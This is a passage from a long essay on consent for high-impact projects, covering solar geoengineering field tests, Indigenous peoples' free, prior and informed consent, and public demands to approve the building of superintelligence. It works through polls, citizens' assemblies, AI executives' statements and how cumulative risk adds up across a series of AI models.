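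A July 2020 comment letter published by Legal Planet (2020), an environmental law blog, had already argued for judging an experiment by its own size. The letter supported broad public engagement on solar geoengineering, but considered one experiment with "vanishingly small environmental impact" the wrong place for it and recommended that a dedicated body handle the wider concerns. According to Oksanen, the advisory committee's draft plan for public engagement similarly said that no single research project should have to answer questions about who would decide on deployment, or whether the prospect of geoengineering would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

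There are good reasons not to base consent for research on the worst use anyone might make of the results. Under that rule, even a computer model of the stratosphere would need the world's permission. Research can also reveal reasons not to use a technology, for example by showing that the particles clump together or damage the ozone layer. Forgoing research is also risky. Ken Caldeira, a climate scientist quoted in the Global Resilience Institute's *An Indigenous Group’s Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice*, said that solar geoengineering may one day be urgently needed.

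The argument for measuring the enterprise is that research rarely stays separate from use. A field experiment creates specialists and funders with an interest in continuing, and the philosopher Stephen Gardiner has called the result "institutional momentum". Oksanen writes that Indigenous peoples have learned to object early, before developers can point to the money already spent. The *Saramaka* rule on cumulative impact also requires assessors to look beyond a single project, but it covers only existing and proposed projects, and nobody at Harvard had proposed deployment.

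How much consent a step needs should depend less on the size of the step or of the whole project than on how far the step commits people to the next one. By that test, the Kiruna flight needed little more than a conversation with the people living under it, because the programme could still have been stopped afterwards. A gene drive release needs much more, because the insects may keep spreading the modified genes whatever the researchers decide next. It is harder to say where training an AI model falls between these two.

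The 2020 letter was right that a dedicated body should deal with the wider concerns, but no such body existed. In 2021, the Sami could raise those concerns only by objecting to the balloon.

### Could the world consent to geoengineering?

If the enterprise is what counts, almost everyone on Earth is affected, including people not yet born. Philosophers first looked to medical ethics for an answer. Slate's *Should geoengineering tests be governed by the principles of medical ethics?* (2010) describes a geoengineering meeting that year at Asilomar in California, where ethicists started from the Belmont Report of 1979. This American statement of research ethics requires scientists to get informed consent from their test subjects.

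One of those ethicists, David Morrow, had already worked out a version of this idea in 2009 with the climate scientists Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer. They proposed three principles, which they restated in a 2013 book chapter (Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer, in *Political Legitimacy in Decisions about Experiments in Solar Radiation Management*). The principle of respect requires researchers to secure the global public's consent "in some appropriate form" before an experiment begins. The principle of beneficence and justice requires them to protect basic rights, keep the risks low relative to the benefits, and try to distribute both fairly. The principle of minimization requires that an experiment not last longer, cover more area or affect the climate more than is necessary to test its hypothesis.

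The chapter applied these principles only to experiments large enough to change the climate of a region or the planet. To measure the cooling, researchers would have to spray enough aerosol, for long enough, that the effect stood out from normal variation in the weather. A test on that scale might itself disrupt rainfall and harvests for millions of people. The chapter excluded small field tests, such as the release of a few tons of aerosol from one aeroplane. By that standard SCoPEx, which would have released at most 2 kilograms, did not need the world's consent, although the chapter acknowledged that the boundary between small and large tests was fuzzy.

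They also explained where the medical comparison fails. A patient can join an antidepressant trial without anyone else having to take the drug, but a large solar geoengineering experiment would involve everybody. Requiring each person's informed consent would rule out all such experiments, since one person among billions could block them by refusing. Morrow and colleagues replied that societies rarely require unanimity for collective decisions. Governments put fluoride in drinking water and run compulsory pension schemes even though some citizens object.

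They concluded that what matters for collective decisions is the legitimacy of whoever makes them. They adapted a standard from the political theorists Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, and argued that a global institution could approve experiments if it had the continuing consent of democratic states, respected human rights, did more good than the feasible alternatives, and was open enough for the public to monitor and penalize it. They also wanted the larger non-democratic states to agree, because so much of the world's population lives in them. Deployment might need stricter conditions.

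This solves the problem of unanimity by letting governments speak for their people, which Indigenous peoples have reason to distrust. Morrow and colleagues acknowledged that existing governments and campaign groups may not represent the most vulnerable people well. They wanted the institution to engage these people directly but did not propose giving them the power to refuse.

Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher of technology, doubted that they had dispensed with consent. His 2016 article *Consenting to Geoengineering* distinguished three kinds of consent and found serious problems with each.

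| Kind of consent | What it means | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | People are asked and actually agree | Nobody can ask everyone, or anyone not yet born; the effects are too uncertain to inform people properly; those who object cannot opt out |
| Implied | People's acceptance of similar risks elsewhere counts as agreement | No known risk is clearly similar; experts would end up deciding for everyone else |
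| Hypothetical | People would agree under suitable conditions | Nobody has in fact agreed; people with different ideas of a good life may not accept the same conditions |

Wong argued that an institution of the kind Morrow and colleagues wanted would still rely on hypothetical or implied consent, or on people delegating the decision to it. But he mainly objected to the assumption that only explicit consent counts. Critics had called stratospheric spraying undemocratic because people could not decide on it directly. Wong thought this "an unwarranted leap" because it assumes a participatory model of democracy, in which everyone affected must take part in the decision. Someone who prefers representative democracy may not require everyone to take part.

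He did not say which model is right. One could argue openly for a political ideal and derive the kind of consent required from it, or start from the particular technology and what the people affected believe makes a decision legitimate. He noted that the first approach will struggle to win worldwide agreement. The second is more flexible but helps little when those people disagree about legitimacy, as they surely would over the climate.

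Wong shows that the lack of explicit consent doesn't by itself rule out geoengineering, but he doesn't show that a weaker form of consent would be enough. His objections to implied and hypothetical consent are at least as serious as his objections to explicit consent. For example, someone exposed to a failed monsoon is unlikely to be satisfied that a rational person would have agreed to the risk.

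He mentioned group consent only briefly, as a controversial idea that needed more work. But free, prior and informed consent is group consent, and it has been practiced for decades under the law on Indigenous peoples. The world could in principle decide the same way, with each people consenting or refusing as a group, instead of asking eight billion individuals. It would then need a rule for cases where some peoples accept and others refuse. The full global consensus that the Saami Council demanded would let any one people stop the project, while majority rule would let the majority impose a risk that the others had rejected.

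Refusing solar geoengineering can also impose serious risks on other people, which is rarely true of refusing a dam or a mine on one's own land. If the river people refuse geoengineering on behalf of everyone, the planet goes on warming, and a country suffering deadly heat may say that it never consented to that either. This doesn't justify geoengineering, since governments could cut emissions instead.

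### Local consent and global rules

Consent has worked best for experiments with a clear location. Oksanen describes an Australian test near the Great Barrier Reef of cloud brightening, which aims to make clouds reflect more sunlight. The researchers obtained the consent of the Manduburra, the traditional owners of the area, who sent an observer. Consent was disputed in an earlier experiment off Haida Gwaii, in British Columbia, where an entrepreneur had iron dumped in the sea to fertilise it. One of the islands' two Haida band councils had approved the project, but many Haida said that this council had not spoken for the majority, so its approval could hardly count as the consent of the Haida people.

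Neither case offers a method for asking people on other continents for consent. Proposals for the larger experiments have so far relied mostly on expert review. Legal Planet's *An Ethical Framework for Climate Intervention Research* (2024) describes a 2024 ethics framework from the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, that calls for an independent body to approve risky research before it starts, with closer scrutiny as the risk or scale increases. Under this framework, the people affected do not make the decision. Gupta (2025), in a presentation on research governance, said that larger experiments need more political control and consent, including "globally inclusive decision-making" where harm might cross borders. Gupta also listed where to draw the line between small and large experiments as an unsolved problem.

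Jinnah, Talati and colleagues (2024), members of the SCoPEx advisory committee, argued in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* that setting standard or centralised rules in advance could reduce the tension around such tests. SCoPEx published its plans and invited comments, and it never flew. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* reports that experiments visible to the public have met strong resistance while similar work goes ahead in less visible settings. The current rules may therefore discourage openness, because a research team that wants to fly has a reason to tell as few people as possible.

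## Calls for public consent to superintelligence, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, a growing number of critics have accused leading AI companies of a failure of consent over their plans to build machines that outperform people. The companies have been open about this goal, unlike geoengineering researchers, who have reason to keep their experiments quiet, but they announced it without asking the public to agree to it.

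These critics want different things. An announcement lets people prepare for a decision but gives them no part in it. Consultation requires the decision-maker to listen to them. Under majority approval, a project goes ahead only if most voters or their representatives support it. A smaller group's power to refuse is stronger still, since it can stop a project that most people want. In a national referendum on the dam, the rest of the country could outvote the river people.

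### Early demands and the "democratic greenlight"

The idea of public consent predates ChatGPT. In 2016 Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, told The New Yorker that the company was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that if he weren't involved, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, a September 2026 essay in Truthdig, the philosopher Émile Torres wrote that OpenAI never kept this promise. An elected board would have gone well beyond consultation, because a board can stop its company's projects.

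The complaint spread in 2023, once chatbots had made AI familiar to most people. In June, Landemore, Sorota and Tang argued in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023) that randomly chosen citizens should have a role in governing AI. Choosing people by lot, as courts choose jurors, produces a rough cross-section of the public without an election that companies could influence. Later that year, Sigal Samuel wrote in Vox that Americans distrusted technology executives after their experience with social media and were asking whether the benefits of smarter-than-human AI outweighed the drawbacks. Mind Matters' *New Poll Says Most People Don’t Want “Super AI”* (2023) quotes the article at length.

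The philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal made a fuller argument in *AGI and Democracy* (2024). They defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any cognitive task at least as well as the median human, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. They objected that public debate had dealt only with rules for how companies develop AI, not with whether people want AGI at all. They called for a "democratic greenlight" first. In a democracy, they reasoned, people govern together, at least through their representatives, so a few companies should not make a choice that would transform everyone's lives.

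Lazar and Pascal also distinguished democratic inputs from democratic control. A company that invites inputs chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. They expected the public interest to conflict with investors' returns at many points, and thought that the tens of billions of dollars invested would then determine the agenda. If the public did choose AGI, they wanted a well-funded public research programme alongside the private ones.

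Such inputs amount to consultation at most, while the greenlight is a form of majority approval, though the approval would come only from democracies. AGI would also affect people under other kinds of government, and the proposal gives them no way to agree or refuse.

Lazar and Pascal had a further worry that makes any approval harder to give. If engineers made AGI perfectly safe and it governed better than people do, voters would be tempted to let it run agencies, then choose which problems to tackle, and eventually set society's priorities. They doubted that a constitution could reserve those decisions for humans, because research on automation shows that people who only supervise a machine do it badly when it matters.

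If they are right, the public might be unable to withdraw its approval. The UN Expert Mechanism calls for consent to have set times for review and renewal, but a public that had handed its decisions to a machine could not carry out those reviews. A vote in favour of AGI would therefore need to specify in advance which powers people would keep.

### Using AI as a form of consent

Defenders of the companies can reply that the public has already agreed by using the products. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72 per cent of US adults have tried at least one major AI tool, up from 50 per cent in November 2024. This evidence deserves some weight, because people can tell a pollster that AI is frightening without giving anything up, whereas those who return to a chatbot every day show that they find it worth their time and sometimes their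 money.

People who use a chatbot show only that they like the chatbot. If the river people drive on the gravel road once it exists, that doesn't mean they agreed to its construction, let alone to the dam. This is why the UN experts want separate consent to each relevant aspect of a project. Someone who asks an AI system to tidy up a letter has expressed no view on whether a company should build a system that outperforms all humans at nearly everything. The Rutgers researchers found that Americans are much less comfortable with AI making decisions about them than with using it themselves.

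Use also fails the ordinary tests for free, prior and informed consent. It can't be prior, because it comes after a company has built the system. It is often not fully free, because employers may require it and refusing can cut people off. Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* gives the example of smartphones, which a person can give up only by losing touch with some of their community. And users learn what a product can do today, which tells them little about what its successors might do to the world. Superintelligence would also affect the 28 per cent who hadn't used a major AI tool.

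### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known demand for public agreement is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. Signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and once the project also has "strong public buy-in".

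The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, Prince Harry and public figures from the political left and right. The centre's newsletter put the total at over 50,000. By late July 2026 the Statement's site showed 71,390, or about one person in 115,000 worldwide, including 5,000 who had signed through the campaign group Ekō. A petition attracts people who already agree with it, so the total doesn't measure public opinion.

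The Statement's starting point, a prohibition, matters more than the number of people who signed it. Most proposals to regulate AI let companies build a system unless somebody finds a reason to stop them. The Statement would instead prohibit superintelligence until both conditions are met, so a public that is undecided or has not been asked counts as not having agreed. A consent requirement works the same way, because a developer cannot treat a people's silence as permission to build the dam.

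The project also needs both scientific consensus and public support, and neither can make up for the lack of the other. *Saramaka* similarly requires an independent impact assessment in addition to consent. The resemblance seems accidental. The Statement does not mention *Saramaka* or free, prior and informed consent, and neither Torres nor Lazar and Pascal cite them. All of them use ordinary political language about permission and democracy.

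The organisers did not define "strong public buy-in". "Strong" suggests more than 51 per cent, but not how much more. It is also unclear which public they meant. Suppose that 60 per cent of Americans favoured building superintelligence and 60 per cent of Indians opposed it. Counting by country would give a tie, but counting by person would give a clear majority against, because India has about four times as many people. The organisers also did not specify who would do the counting, or whether support would have to last through years of development.

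The word "buy-in" is ambiguous. Managers use it for the support they hope to win for a plan they have already made, which a company could try to get through advertising. In its press release on the Statement, the Future of Life Institute complained instead that companies were proceeding without "broad public consent", which implies that the public could have refused. The sensible reading is that the Statement requires approval by a large majority, which would let the public as a whole, but not a single people or country, keep the prohibition in place.

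A short text can attract bishops and computer scientists partly because it leaves such matters open. But a government that wanted to lift the prohibition could then choose whichever measure of buy-in supported lifting it.

### What the polls found

Opinion polls are the most obvious measure, and the Statement's organisers published one at the same time. A reader quoted its main results in the discussion under a forum post, *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025). Of the American adults surveyed, 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5 per cent supported the status quo, which the organisers described as "fast, unregulated development". People content with current policy might not describe it that way.

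The Future of Life Institute said these results showed "a clear disconnect" between the companies' mission and what the American public wants. It also invited independent researchers to run more such surveys, which is welcome because the institute campaigns for a prohibition and is not the ideal body to measure support for one.

Polls in 2026 asked about policy more than about superintelligence itself. The three below differ in whom they sampled and in what they asked.

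| Poll | People asked | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 10 and 11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters, margin of error 4.2 points | Pairs of policy options for advanced AI | Mandatory safety and security standards won every pairing that included them; no regulation always lost |
| Wall Street Journal, 2026 | Americans | Immediate federal regulation; a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place | 57 per cent for regulation, 63 per cent for the pause |
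| Pew, 2026 | US adults | Feelings about the growing use of AI in daily life | Half more concerned than excited, 10 per cent more excited than concerned |

The first poll, from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), asked people to choose between two policies at a time. When a pollster offers five policies at once, similar ones split their supporters, and an unpopular policy can come first. Pairwise choices avoid this. A policy that beats each of the others in turn, which voting theorists call a Condorcet winner, has a good claim to be what the group prefers, though only among the policies the pollster included.

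*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cited the Wall Street Journal figures as evidence that most people think a few executives and officials are governing AI in the wrong way. Austin describes the pause as covering both AI development and data centre construction. Some of the 63 per cent may therefore care mostly about a data centre planned near their home and be happy for the research to continue elsewhere.

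Torres cited the Pew figures and concluded that the public would probably end the enterprise if it could vote. This doesn't follow, because people can be more concerned than excited about cars in their street without wanting to abolish cars. The same essay mentions a Glassdoor survey in which 43 per cent of US employees viewed AI positively, down from 81 per cent in 2019. This is a steep fall, but it leaves a large minority who might well vote to continue.

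The polls show that Americans want much more control over AI than they have, but not whether most would accept superintelligence under strict rules. The 64 per cent who want safety proven first seem close to supporting a prohibition, but a company could cite the June poll to argue that voters want standards, which are needed only if development goes ahead. Both interpretations could be true of the same people. All the respondents live in the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's population.

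### Why answering a poll is not consent

Even a perfect poll, with a worldwide sample and neutral wording, would not amount to consent, partly because its result doesn't change anyone's duties. If a people withholds consent to a mine, the state has a duty to stop or to justify going ahead, but no new duty arises when 64 per cent of a sample say that companies should wait.

Respondents also answer from what they already know. In the Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, most adults claimed at least a basic understanding of AI, but just under half could accurately assess its ability to deceive people. A telephone or online survey takes a few minutes, which is too little time to inform anyone to the UN experts' standard. Its margin of error accounts for chance in who was sampled, but not for how many people would have answered differently after a week of study.

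Poll respondents also cannot bargain. The river people might accept the dam if the government moved it upstream and gave them a share of the electricity revenue, and the talks are partly meant to find such terms. In a poll, the pollster writes the options and each respondent picks one. The respondents never meet, and none has a mandate to speak for others. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, writes that polls indicate only broadly how the public may judge different proposals, which seems right.

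Researchers sometimes blur the difference between measuring public opinion and obtaining consent. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) surveyed American attitudes to ways of governing AI. Such a survey can help a legislature find rules that people would accept, but since the American Declaration of Independence, "the consent of the governed" has meant consent given through institutions whose leaders people can vote out.

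Polls are better at showing that consent is missing than at showing that it exists, because consent has to be informed and a refusal does not. Even a poorly informed "not yet" is a legitimate answer. If only one American in twenty supports the present course, nobody can plausibly claim that the public has agreed to it.

### A citizens' assembly to set the pace

A citizens' assembly is meant to fix several of these faults. Organisers choose ordinary people, usually by lot, give them time and expert advice, and let them debate before they reach a conclusion. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, had worked on the 2023 proposal to involve randomly chosen citizens. On 23 September 2026 they returned to the subject with a more specific purpose.

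*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) starts from the fact that the heads of the leading AI companies had begun to say that development was moving too fast. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called on the US government to back an international slowdown. But no company could slow down alone, and the American and Chinese governments each feared giving the other an advantage.

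The two writers compare this to a stag hunt, a game theory scenario from a parable by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each can leave at any time to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, and a hunter leaves only for fear that somebody else will leave first.

To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose a company values a shared slowdown at 4, racing at 3 whatever its rivals do, and slowing down alone at 0. If it thinks its rivals will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 4p to it on average. It should therefore slow down when 4p is greater than 3, which means it is more than 75 per cent confident that they will too. Nobody has to force the company to slow down if it has good enough grounds for trusting its rivals.

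Landemore and Tang call the remedy an assurance mechanism and think it needs verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, which is a start on verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to trust the findings. The proposed assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of the companies and national governments.

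The argument depends on whether the race is a stag hunt. If the payoff for racing while everyone else holds back were changed to 5, the company would do better by racing whatever the others did, and trusting them to hold back would only make racing more tempting. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, which calls for enforcement. Landemore and Tang reject this model because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. An executive or president who thinks the danger is small, or the prize enormous, will assign different payoffs.

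Independence from governments makes the assembly more credible, but leaves it with no authority over anyone unless companies and states agree to follow its conclusions. The essay's title promises that the people will set the pace, which is more than consultation and would presumably include the power to set it at zero. Yet the essay calls for assurance instead of coercion. Without a prior commitment from those building the systems, the assembly would be a very good consultation, but the builders could still decide alone.

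It would not give any particular people a power to refuse either. If organisers chose 1,000 members by lot from the whole world, around 58 would be Indigenous, going by the ILO's population estimate. A people the size of the Saramaka would have one member in about every 240 such assemblies. An assembly could therefore represent humanity as a whole quite well and still leave out nearly all small peoples.

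Landemore had earlier described a larger process that would partly address this problem. In Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she wrote that, given a few years, the right course would be to hold in-person deliberations in as many countries as possible, ending in a global assembly and ideally combined with local referenda. She feared there might not be time. Such a process would let people in each place answer for themselves, though a local "no" would have an effect only if others had agreed to respect it.

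Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires*, a column published after the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, asked when the rest of the world had consented to AI and called for a referendum on technologies that affect all of humanity. A referendum reaches far more people than an assembly and gives a clear answer, so it is the plainest example of majority approval. But it usually reduces the matter to yes or no, and no institution has the authority to hold one worldwide. Austin's more conventional demand is for representative, transparent and accountable governance, which elected institutions could provide without a direct public vote on AI.

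### Whether to build it, or how to use it

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agrees with many of these critics that people like him should not decide alone. In a November 2025 interview on *60 Minutes*, Anderson Cooper asked who had elected him and Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei answered (Fortune, 2025). He said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and that this was one reason he had always supported regulation. In a later policy essay, Amodei called for collective action and announced that Anthropic was releasing a legislative proposal on testing frontier models, the most capable ones.

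He went further on 12 September 2026 in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Landemore and Tang, he called for slower improvement in AI models, promised the independent evaluators their access, and spoke of "democratic coordination" on safety limits and "global coordination" between countries. Altman agreed within hours. The essay also states that "society must have a say in how this technology is used".

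The journalist Garrison Lovely thinks the last word of that sentence shows that society would get a say in how people use superintelligence only after someone had already decided that it should exist. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) argues that a legitimate democratic process for such a technology "would start with deciding whether to build it in the first place". Lovely gives the example of an exercise in which Anthropic and a nonprofit asked around 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide its AI, Claude. Lovely calls this little more than market research, because the participants could suggest changes, but Anthropic decided what to do with their suggestions and never asked them whether to build the system.

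Lazar and Pascal drew the same distinction between inputs and control, and it is a good one. Under the law on Indigenous peoples, a government has not consulted the people living on a river about a dam if it asks them only about minor details such as its colour. But Lovely is too sure of how a vote would go when he writes that nobody voted for this project, "nor would they if given the chance". The polls do not establish that, and a democratic process has to be able to end in a "yes".

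Lovely also asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who developed nuclear weapons first and was merely open to letting governments have a say in their use. The comparison shows how odd it is for a private company to hold this much power. It is less helpful on consent, because the US government built the first nuclear weapons in secret, without asking voters. Government control of superintelligence would not by itself mean that the public had agreed to it.

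In an interview the day after his essay appeared, CBS asked Amodei whether he would give up the technology to the government. He replied, "To the right combination of governments." He worried that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He was unsure about "handing over" the technology, but suggested that several elected governments could oversee it or govern it jointly, and said this would be "the work of years".

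For now, Amodei offers the public information, through outside evaluators, and a form of consultation about how AI is used. For the future, he suggests joint oversight by elected governments, which would be majority approval through representatives if those governments could order a company to stop. He has not offered the public a vote on whether to build. *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (Bolt, 2026), an article for the conservative site Townhall, presents him as explaining why voters shouldn't decide AI's future, which is blunter than what he told CBS.

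When Axios reported in November 2026 that some people at Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems, Amodei called it absurd to attribute that view to him. He said he had constantly written about the need for "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI. There is no reason to doubt that he means it, but his timetable may leave little time for such processes. Lovely points out that Amodei has also written that powerful AI, which he likens to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", could arrive as soon as the following year. Earlier in 2026, Amodei said he would not yet give representative governments a part in writing Claude's principles, because legislation is so slow.

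Consent has to come before the decision it concerns, even though legislatures are slow and waiting for them has drawbacks, such as delaying medical research that might help patients. If joint governance takes years to set up and superintelligence takes one year to build, governments will be discussing a system that already exists.

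## Does an effect on everyone create a right to consent?

The demands for public consent to superintelligence come from ordinary democratic ideas. The law on Indigenous peoples would give them a firmer basis if its graduated rule also protected the public at large. An argument that it does would have four steps:

1. The participation that a government owes people rises with a project's impact on them.
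2. Superintelligence would have a greater impact than any project a court has yet judged.
3. The people it would affect hold a right comparable to the one that Indigenous and tribal peoples hold.
4. So those people must at least have the chance to give or refuse consent before anyone builds it.

If the first three steps are true, the fourth follows, because the rule already requires consent for projects with much smaller effects. But this is an argument by analogy, and each of the first three steps needs more support than it first seems to.

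### Why higher stakes might call for stronger consent

Doctors also use a sliding scale, to judge whether patients can make their own decisions. In most countries, patients who can do so choose their own treatment, and somebody else chooses for those who can't. *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) traces the debate over this scale to a 1984 article by James Drane. Under the scale, patients should have to show more ability to understand and reason as the stakes rise. Someone choosing between two similar antibiotics would have to show little, while someone who wants doctors to withdraw life support would have to show a lot. An English court took the same view in 1992: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required."

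One argument for the scale is that a doctor can make the mistake of overruling a competent patient or of carrying out an incompetent patient's harmful choice, and the second mistake gets worse as the stakes rise. Suppose, for illustration, that overruling a competent patient is a wrong of size 1, and that carrying out an incompetent patient's choice does harm of size h. If the doctor thinks the patient is competent with probability q, the expected harm is (1 − q)h from obeying and q from overruling, so obeying is better when q is greater than h/(1 + h). To obey, the doctor needs to be more than 50 per cent confident that the patient is competent when h is 1, and more than 90 per cent confident when h is 9.

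The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who also defended the scale, accepted that it could make a patient competent to agree to an operation but not to refuse it. If she needs a safe operation to save her life, agreeing carries little risk and refusing carries a great deal. Mark Wicclair raised this asymmetry as a problem, and other critics think it makes no sense, because she needs the same information for either choice.

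Wilks's *The Debate over Risk-related Standards of Competence* (1997) defended the scale against Wicclair. Wilks later gave the example of a moderately skilled acrobat, who may be competent to walk a tightrope with a net below but not without one. Lawlor's *Cake or Death?* (2016) adds a case from a comedy routine in which an inquisitor offers people a choice between cake and death. The choice is extremely easy, but it makes sense to demand more competence of someone who picks death.

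Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, replies that people can be fully able to make a decision that is bad for them. He would require the same ability for every choice but better evidence of it for riskier ones. Of the 41 publications that Berens and Kim reviewed, 22 supported raising the required ability with the risk, 12 supported raising only the required evidence, and 7 endorsed neither view. The calculation above supports raising only the required evidence, since it concerns how sure the doctor must be, not how able the patient must be.

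Medicine supports the first step of the argument less than one might expect. Doctors normally need a competent adult's consent even for an antibiotic. Higher stakes call for stronger evidence that the patient can decide, rather than a move from consultation to consent. The equivalent for projects would be to require stronger evidence that people understood and freely agreed to a dam than to a gravel road, and stronger evidence still for superintelligence.

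The medical scale could also harm the people it is meant to protect. A ministry could claim that the river people aren't competent to refuse the dam, because a refusal would leave the city's hospitals without reliable power. An AI company could say that refusing superintelligence means giving up cures, so a worried public must prove it understands the subject before its refusal counts. But "not yet" justifies a lower standard of competence than "yes", because people can reconsider a refusal next year but may be unable to undo a decision to build. Patients who need those cures would still be harmed by the delay.

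A better reason for moving from consultation to consent is that people can't recover from some losses. Villagers who lose the argument over a road may win the next one over a school or a clinic, so they can reasonably accept a system in which the government listens and then decides. A people that loses its valley has no comparable chance to recover. Planners' assurances are also less reliable when the planners can't foresee a project's effects, as Stavenhagen observed of large dams. Neither reason depends on the people being Indigenous, so both would apply to superintelligence if the gravest forecasts are right.

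The legal scale measures a project's impact on protected rights, not its size or novelty, so anyone who applies it to superintelligence has to say which rights are at stake. The obvious ones are the right to life and the right to take part in government. But a threat to an important right does not always give the people under threat the power to refuse the project. Governments usually protect life by setting safety standards, and they can license a chemical plant without the neighbours' consent.

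### What is known about the impact

No superintelligence exists, so every claim about its impact is a forecast. That alone doesn't refute the second step, because impact assessments are forecasts too, and judges ruled against Nicaragua over a canal that nobody had built. But the canal's planners could work out how much forest its lake would flood. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for superintelligence, because its effects would depend on what the system could do, who controlled it and whether it followed their instructions.

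A system that outperformed all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks would, almost by definition, change who does paid work and who makes important decisions, provided that people used it. Forecasts of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control are less certain because they depend on further claims about how such a system would behave, which experts dispute. The argument for consent is therefore better supported when it starts from the transfer of work and decisions to machines, although extinction would be by far the greater harm.

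People also disagree about whether the overall effect would be good. This matters less under the *Saramaka* rule, which requires consent for projects with a major impact even when the government promises large benefits. A company would also struggle to convince a court that its technology will have only a minor impact if it tells investors that the technology will transform the economy.

In the second step, "greater" can mean that a project affects more people or that it affects them more severely. Superintelligence would affect far more people than any mine or canal has, but the legal scale depends on how severely a project affects a people's rights, not on how many people it affects. The consent rule protected the Saramaka even though they were few. The Endorois had already lost their pastures and sacred sites to a game reserve, so a new technology would have to do great damage to affect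 them more severely than that. Only the disputed forecasts support the claim that superintelligence would affect people more severely than earlier projects have.

### One model or the whole effort

The size of the impact also depends on what counts as the project. Suppose a company plans ten AI models, each more capable than the last, and each adds a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe. A regulator requires public consent for any project with a risk above 5 per cent. If the regulator assesses each model separately, the company never needs consent, even though the ten models together exceed the threshold.

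The chance of getting through all ten safely is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 per cent, so the programme carries a risk of about 18 per cent. The total risk passes the 5 per cent threshold with the third model. To keep the whole programme below 5 per cent, the company would have to limit each model's risk to about half a per cent. If five companies ran such programmes and their risks were independent, the combined risk would be about 64 per cent, even though no single model would have needed consent.

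These totals assume that each model brings a new danger. If all ten shared one hidden flaw that would either cause a catastrophe at once or never do so, a safe first model would be evidence that the other nine were safe, and the total might be little more than 2 per cent. But later models might be more dangerous because they are more capable, which would push the total above 18 per cent. A regulator would need to know how the risks are related, and assessing each model separately won't show this.

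The *Saramaka* rule on cumulative impact supports judging the whole programme. The leading AI companies have announced superintelligence as their goal, whereas the SCoPEx researchers had not proposed deployment, so the companies have less reason to expect each model to be judged separately.

A company might reply that its safety research removes as much risk as its new models add. Barry and Cullity discuss this kind of reasoning in a 2022 paper listed in PhilArchive's *Results for 'risk impositions'*. They conclude that a person who takes an excessive risk with other people's safety can sometimes, but not always, make this permissible by also doing something that reduces the risk by the same amount. For AI, someone other than the company would at least have to check that the two amounts match, and the people at risk might reasonably want the safety research without the new model.

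Treating the whole effort as one project could mean asking the public to approve all ten models before the first. People would then be agreeing to systems that nobody could yet describe, so their consent could hardly be informed. The regulator could instead measure the risk over the whole programme and ask for consent before each step that would be hard to reverse. This works only if the company can still stop at each stage, which may be impossible once it has released a model that anyone can copy.

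### Whether the public has a comparable right

The third step is the weakest. When Suriname disputed the clan captains' authority to bring the *Saramaka* case, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights explained that any group of people can complain about a violation of their rights. But it applied the consent rule to peoples with a special tie to a territory, and most people have neither such a tie nor a history of dispossession.

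Anaya stated the objection most clearly in 2009, although he wasn't discussing technology. He left most decisions to ordinary democratic politics. He reserved special consultation for decisions that affect Indigenous peoples in ways they don't affect others, because such politics usually fails to protect Indigenous peoples.

On this view, superintelligence resembles the fuel tax more than the dam, because it would affect everybody. This could mean that a project needs consent if it ruins one valley but not if it ruins every valley. That seemingly absurd result makes sense if democracy protects the public well enough. Voters as a whole can remove a government that endangers all of them, while the river people are too few to do so.

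One reply is that Anaya also based the duty on popular sovereignty, which everyone can invoke. But most democrats think an elected parliament satisfies this principle, so it supports the public's claim to be represented more than any separate right to refuse. The same report also gives a practical reason to consult widely, because government programmes can fail from the outset without the "buy-in" of the people they affect. The Statement on Superintelligence uses the same word, but Anaya meant the support a government gains by consulting early, and he did not treat it as a condition for going ahead.

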